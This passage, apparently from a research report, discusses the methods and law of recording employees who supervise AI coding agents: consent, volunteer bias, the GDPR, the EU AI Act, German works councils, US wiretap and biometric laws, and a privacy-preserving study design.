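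An employee who refuses to be recorded can also lose her job, whereas a driver who turned down the Virginia Tech study gave up at most $500. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a New Jersey lawsuit in which a remote worker alleges that her employer fired her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day, or once every three minutes over an eight-hour day. This is only one side's account, but anyone who has heard of such a case has a reason to agree to a recording she dislikes.

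Some of the most common workplace monitoring programs have passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it, according to an investigation by three US universities reported in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026). Employees who agree to take part in a study have not agreed to this sharing, so researchers should use their own recorder instead of the employer's monitoring software.

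Employees can't consent on behalf of the colleagues and clients whose messages appear on their screens. The SHRP 2 team could delete a trip if the driver had not consented, because each trip has one driver. But a screen can show a colleague's chat message beside the agent's window. Deleting every such moment would remove much of the footage of people turning to other things while an agent runs.

### How agent studies got around the problem

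The agent studies described so far mostly avoided these difficulties by recording less, or by recording people who had already made their work public.

Baumann and colleagues used session logs that developers had chosen to publish. They kept only repositories whose licenses allow redistribution, and used software to remove names, email addresses, phone numbers, passwords and access keys from the conversations. Stanford's ethics board ruled the study exempt. The developers had agreed to public logging but not to this particular study, so their consent was less specific than that of a driver who signed a form. The method excludes companies' private code, which is where most people answer to a manager for what their agent does. The team also didn't collect images that users attached to their messages. In one of the paper's examples, a user sends a screenshot to prove that a fix has failed, but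 readers of the published data can't see it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already hold their customers' logs, so they didn't need to ask for volunteers, which greatly reduces the bias that comes from who volunteers. Johnston and colleagues had automated classifiers read the messages and then analyzed only aggregated results, and Anthropic similarly had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions. This protects individual users from curious researchers, but it makes the labels hard to check. Johnston and colleagues could test the classifier that sorts users into developers and other kinds of worker only on a small sample of OpenAI's own employees, whose job titles they compared with its labels. It labeled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. Anyone can check the labels in SWE-chat, because its sessions are public.

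Pu and colleagues asked participants to share only the agent's browser tab, so that they could do private things in other tabs while they waited. One participant texted a partner, shopped for a gift and caught up on email. Another answered a manager's questions. Several wanted to use the time to work with other agents. The log can't show how much of the time in other tabs was spent shopping and how much was spent supervising another agent, and in a study of attention those are nearly opposite findings. The team had to rely on what participants mentioned.

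Albarazi and colleagues' webcam tool processes gaze on the developer's own computer and turns off remote collection by default. But if the developer attaches the recorded context to a question for an AI assistant, the assistant's provider receives it, so local processing protects people only if no other software on the computer sends the data out.

### Who is missing from opt-in data

A study that relies on volunteers measures only people who are willing to be recorded. Suppose a company has 100 developers, of whom 60 read 80% of their agents' changes and 40 read only 20%. The true average is 56%. If 40% of the careful readers volunteer but only 10% of the others do, the study has 24 careful readers and four others, who average 71%. The error could also go the other way, since the most careful people may be the ones who object to recording client data.

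Some work can also be missing from the record after a person has agreed to take part, as abandoned sessions are in SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues calculated how this could affect their average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2.

A pause button, like the one Meta introduced, has a similar effect. Suppose a developer works with customer data for 5% of her hours, and half of her agent's risky actions happen in those hours. If she pauses the recording each time, the study loses only 5% of her working time but half of the risky actions. Researchers still have to offer a pause button, but they can at least log when each pause starts and ends and ask the person to choose a reason from a short list.

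A company can help estimate volunteer bias without identifying anyone. It could give the researchers averages for all staff, such as sessions per week and the share of sessions in auto mode, to compare with the volunteers' figures. If volunteers use auto mode half as often as everyone else, the researchers can give more weight to the few volunteers who use it a lot. Weighting corrects only for measured differences. Comparisons within the same person, such as before and after a change in the default permission mode, are less biased, although people who refuse to be recorded might have reacted differently to the change.

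### European rules on consent and necessity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including screen video, gaze data and agent logs tied to a username. Anyone who collects such data needs one of six legal bases. Consent is the obvious one for research, but it is valid only if people give it freely and can withdraw it at any time without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can freely consent to a request from their employer, because they may fear the consequences of refusing.

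The board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* describe an exception in which a film crew wants to film part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Those who mind get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming and are not penalized. A recording study could work the same way if refusing didn't affect a person's job, and the best way to guarantee this is to keep the employer from learning who refused.

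An employer can instead rely on its legitimate interests, but only if the recording is necessary for its purpose and the employees' interests don't outweigh the employer's. Recording the screen is hard to justify as necessary if counts of overrides would answer the question. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor quoted in BusinessWorld, thinks European law would likely prohibit monitoring like Meta's.

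The GDPR also requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the data, the reasons for collecting it, the risks and the safeguards. European regulators list nine signs of high risk and generally expect an assessment when two are present. Recording employees' computers already has two, because it is systematic monitoring and employees are in a weak position to object.

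In December 2024, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000, partly for using software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and logged employees as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement. The CNIL objected that people also work in meetings and on the phone, and that screenshots can capture passwords and private messages. It also faulted the company for not doing an impact assessment. The objection to counting inactivity applies even more strongly to people who use agents, since a developer may read an agent's changes for ten minutes without typing.

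### Emotions, high-risk systems and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also restricts what software can do with a recording. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from their faces, voices or other bodily signals, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that used a webcam to score workers' frustration while they wait for an agent would probably break this rule.

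Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the ban doesn't cover a school that tracks students' eyes during an online exam, because the software infers no emotions. It does cover emotion recognition software that a school uses to infer students' attention and interest. A study could therefore log which lines a person looked at, but should avoid labeling people as bored or engaged based on their faces. The Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, and gives the example of systems that detect it in pilots and drivers. Albarazi and colleagues' tool can record blinks, but they caution that blinks do not establish fatigue.

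The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. A language model that grades how carefully each employee reviews code could well be high-risk. The Act does not cover screen recorders without AI. An employer that uses a high-risk system of this kind will have to assign a person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers and their representatives beforehand. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act exempts AI systems developed only for scientific research, but a team that uses an off-the-shelf model would have difficulty relying on this exemption.

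### Works councils in Germany

Many German workplaces have a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. The employer can't introduce technology for monitoring employees' behavior or performance without the council's agreement, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. German courts have long applied this rule to any technology suited to such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Agent logs with names and times easily meet that test. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that agreements with a works council must also meet the full requirements of the GDPR.

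In Germany, telling employees that they will be recorded isn't enough to make the recording lawful. In 2017, the Federal Labor Court heard the case of a web developer whose employer told staff that it would log their use of its systems, then installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The court ruled that the employer couldn't use the recordings to justify firing him, because it had no concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious misconduct when it started recording.

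A works council has less say when the employer can't see the data. In January 2024, a labor court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, partly because employees used their own accounts in a browser and the company had no access to what they did there. Researchers could make a similar argument for a study whose data never reaches the employer. The argument would be weaker if the recorder ran on company computers, which the company controls.

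### Wiretaps, notices and biometric data in the United States

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on worker surveillance and that state laws require at most that employers broadly inform workers. That fairly summarizes what an employer may do with its own computers, but several laws can still create legal problems for a research team.

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of communications unless one of the parties consents, so a participant's own consent generally covers her chats and calls. It's less clear whether recording a screen or keyboard counts as interception. In 2004, a federal judge in California dismissed a charge over a hidden keystroke recorder because it captured only signals passing between a keyboard and its computer. In 2016, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the maker of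 a program that copied people's messages and emails almost as they were sent. Illinois law is stricter and prohibits secretly recording a private conversation without the consent of everyone in it.

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to notify employees of electronic monitoring. New York's law requires written notice at hiring, which the employee must acknowledge, but doesn't give her a right to refuse the monitoring. The rules may change soon. *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses' Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) reports that state legislatures are trying to curb abuses of AI-driven surveillance at work.

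Illinois also has a Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers scans of the retina, iris and face geometry. Before a private organization collects such data, it has to publish a schedule for deleting it, tell people in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a signed release. People can sue without showing harm, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Since a 2024 amendment, each person can recover this only once, rather than for every scan.

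A webcam gaze tracker usually locates points on the face to work out where the eyes are pointing. A court might regard this as a scan of face geometry, even though the tracker doesn't try to recognize anyone. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the law doesn't cover data that can't identify a person. A study that stores gaze data with participants' names could hardly rely on that ruling, and getting their signed consent would cost much less than arguing the point in court.

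An employer in Illinois can make signing the biometric release a condition of employment, but in the EU that condition would normally make the consent invalid.

US labor law also protects employees, but not supervisors, who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on such activity. The petition at Meta was probably protected, and software that took screenshots while people signed it could have given the company a list of its critics. In 2022, the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board proposed treating much intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal, but a successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. A research team can avoid the problem by not recording chat programs and never giving the employer data about individuals.

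### Fifty employees in Germany and Illinois

Suppose a university researcher wants to record 50 developers at one company for four weeks, 25 in Germany and 25 in Illinois. She wants screen video, webcam gaze data and agent logs to find out how often people approve work they haven't read. Whatever she records, she needs:

- approval from an ethics board, and consent forms that she collects herself instead of leaving it to managers
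- the company's permission to record its code and its clients' data, in a contract that gives the company only group results
- an impact assessment for the German participants, and the works council's agreement
- a plan for keeping the German data in the EU, or contract terms approved by the European Commission for sending it to the United States

Some requirements depend on the type of recording:

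| Recording | Germany | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Screen video | A good argument that nothing less intrusive would work, and information for colleagues and clients whose messages appear | Participants' consent, and either no sound or the consent of everyone on a call |
| Webcam gaze | Consent that refers specifically to gaze, and no software that infers emotions | A written notice, a signed release and a published deletion schedule |
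| Agent logs | Removal of names and secrets, and a time limit for storage | Participants' consent, and removal of names and secrets |

If the researcher forgot to get releases from the 25 participants in Illinois, and a court decided that the gaze tracker scans faces, she could owe them between $25,000 and $125,000 in total. If she wanted to plant a dangerous prompt in participants' work, the consent form would also have to say that some prompts may be tests, which would make people a little more alert.

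The screen video is the hardest part to justify. Fifty people working eight hours a day for 20 days would produce 8,000 hours of video, most of it unrelated to agents. It would also do little to connect inattention with serious harm, because a researcher could expect only two or three hard-to-reverse incidents. That estimate assumes five sessions per person per day, or 5,000 in total, and a rate of about one such incident per 1,900 sessions, calculated from Tang and colleagues' data.

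A less intrusive design would process most of the data on each participant's laptop and send out only the results:

| Instead of | The laptop records | What this still measures | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen video | Whether the window in front is the agent, the code or something else | An upper limit on the watched share | What the person did in other windows |
| Webcam gaze | How long each changed file was open, and how far the person scrolled | An upper limit on the reviewed share | Whether the person was looking at the screen |
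| Full agent logs | Times, counts, permission modes, and a label for each override | Running time, override rates and response times to prompts | The text needed to check the labels |

Researchers could partly recover some of the losses. Each participant could look through 20 of their own labeled messages and report how many labels were wrong, without showing the messages to anyone. Each could also spend two hours in a meeting room with an eye tracker, supervising an agent on an invented project with no client data. This would produce 100 hours of gaze recordings instead of 8,000, but it would show how often people who keep a file open for a given time read it. Illinois participants would still have to sign the biometric release.

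She could also keep a small sample of ordinary work, as Russell and colleagues did when they selected short clips from four weeks of driving. Saving 24 random 15-second clips per person would produce five hours of screen video in all. Participants could watch each clip and delete it before it left the laptop. They would probably delete the most sensitive ones, so the software should count the deletions and record whether an agent was running during each deleted clip.

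Even this design probably needs the German works council's agreement, because the software runs on company computers and records when people work. That agreement should be much easier to get, since the company never receives anything about an individual. The council could also keep the list of participants so that managers wouldn't know who had taken part. Employees who trust the council might then be more willing to volunteer.
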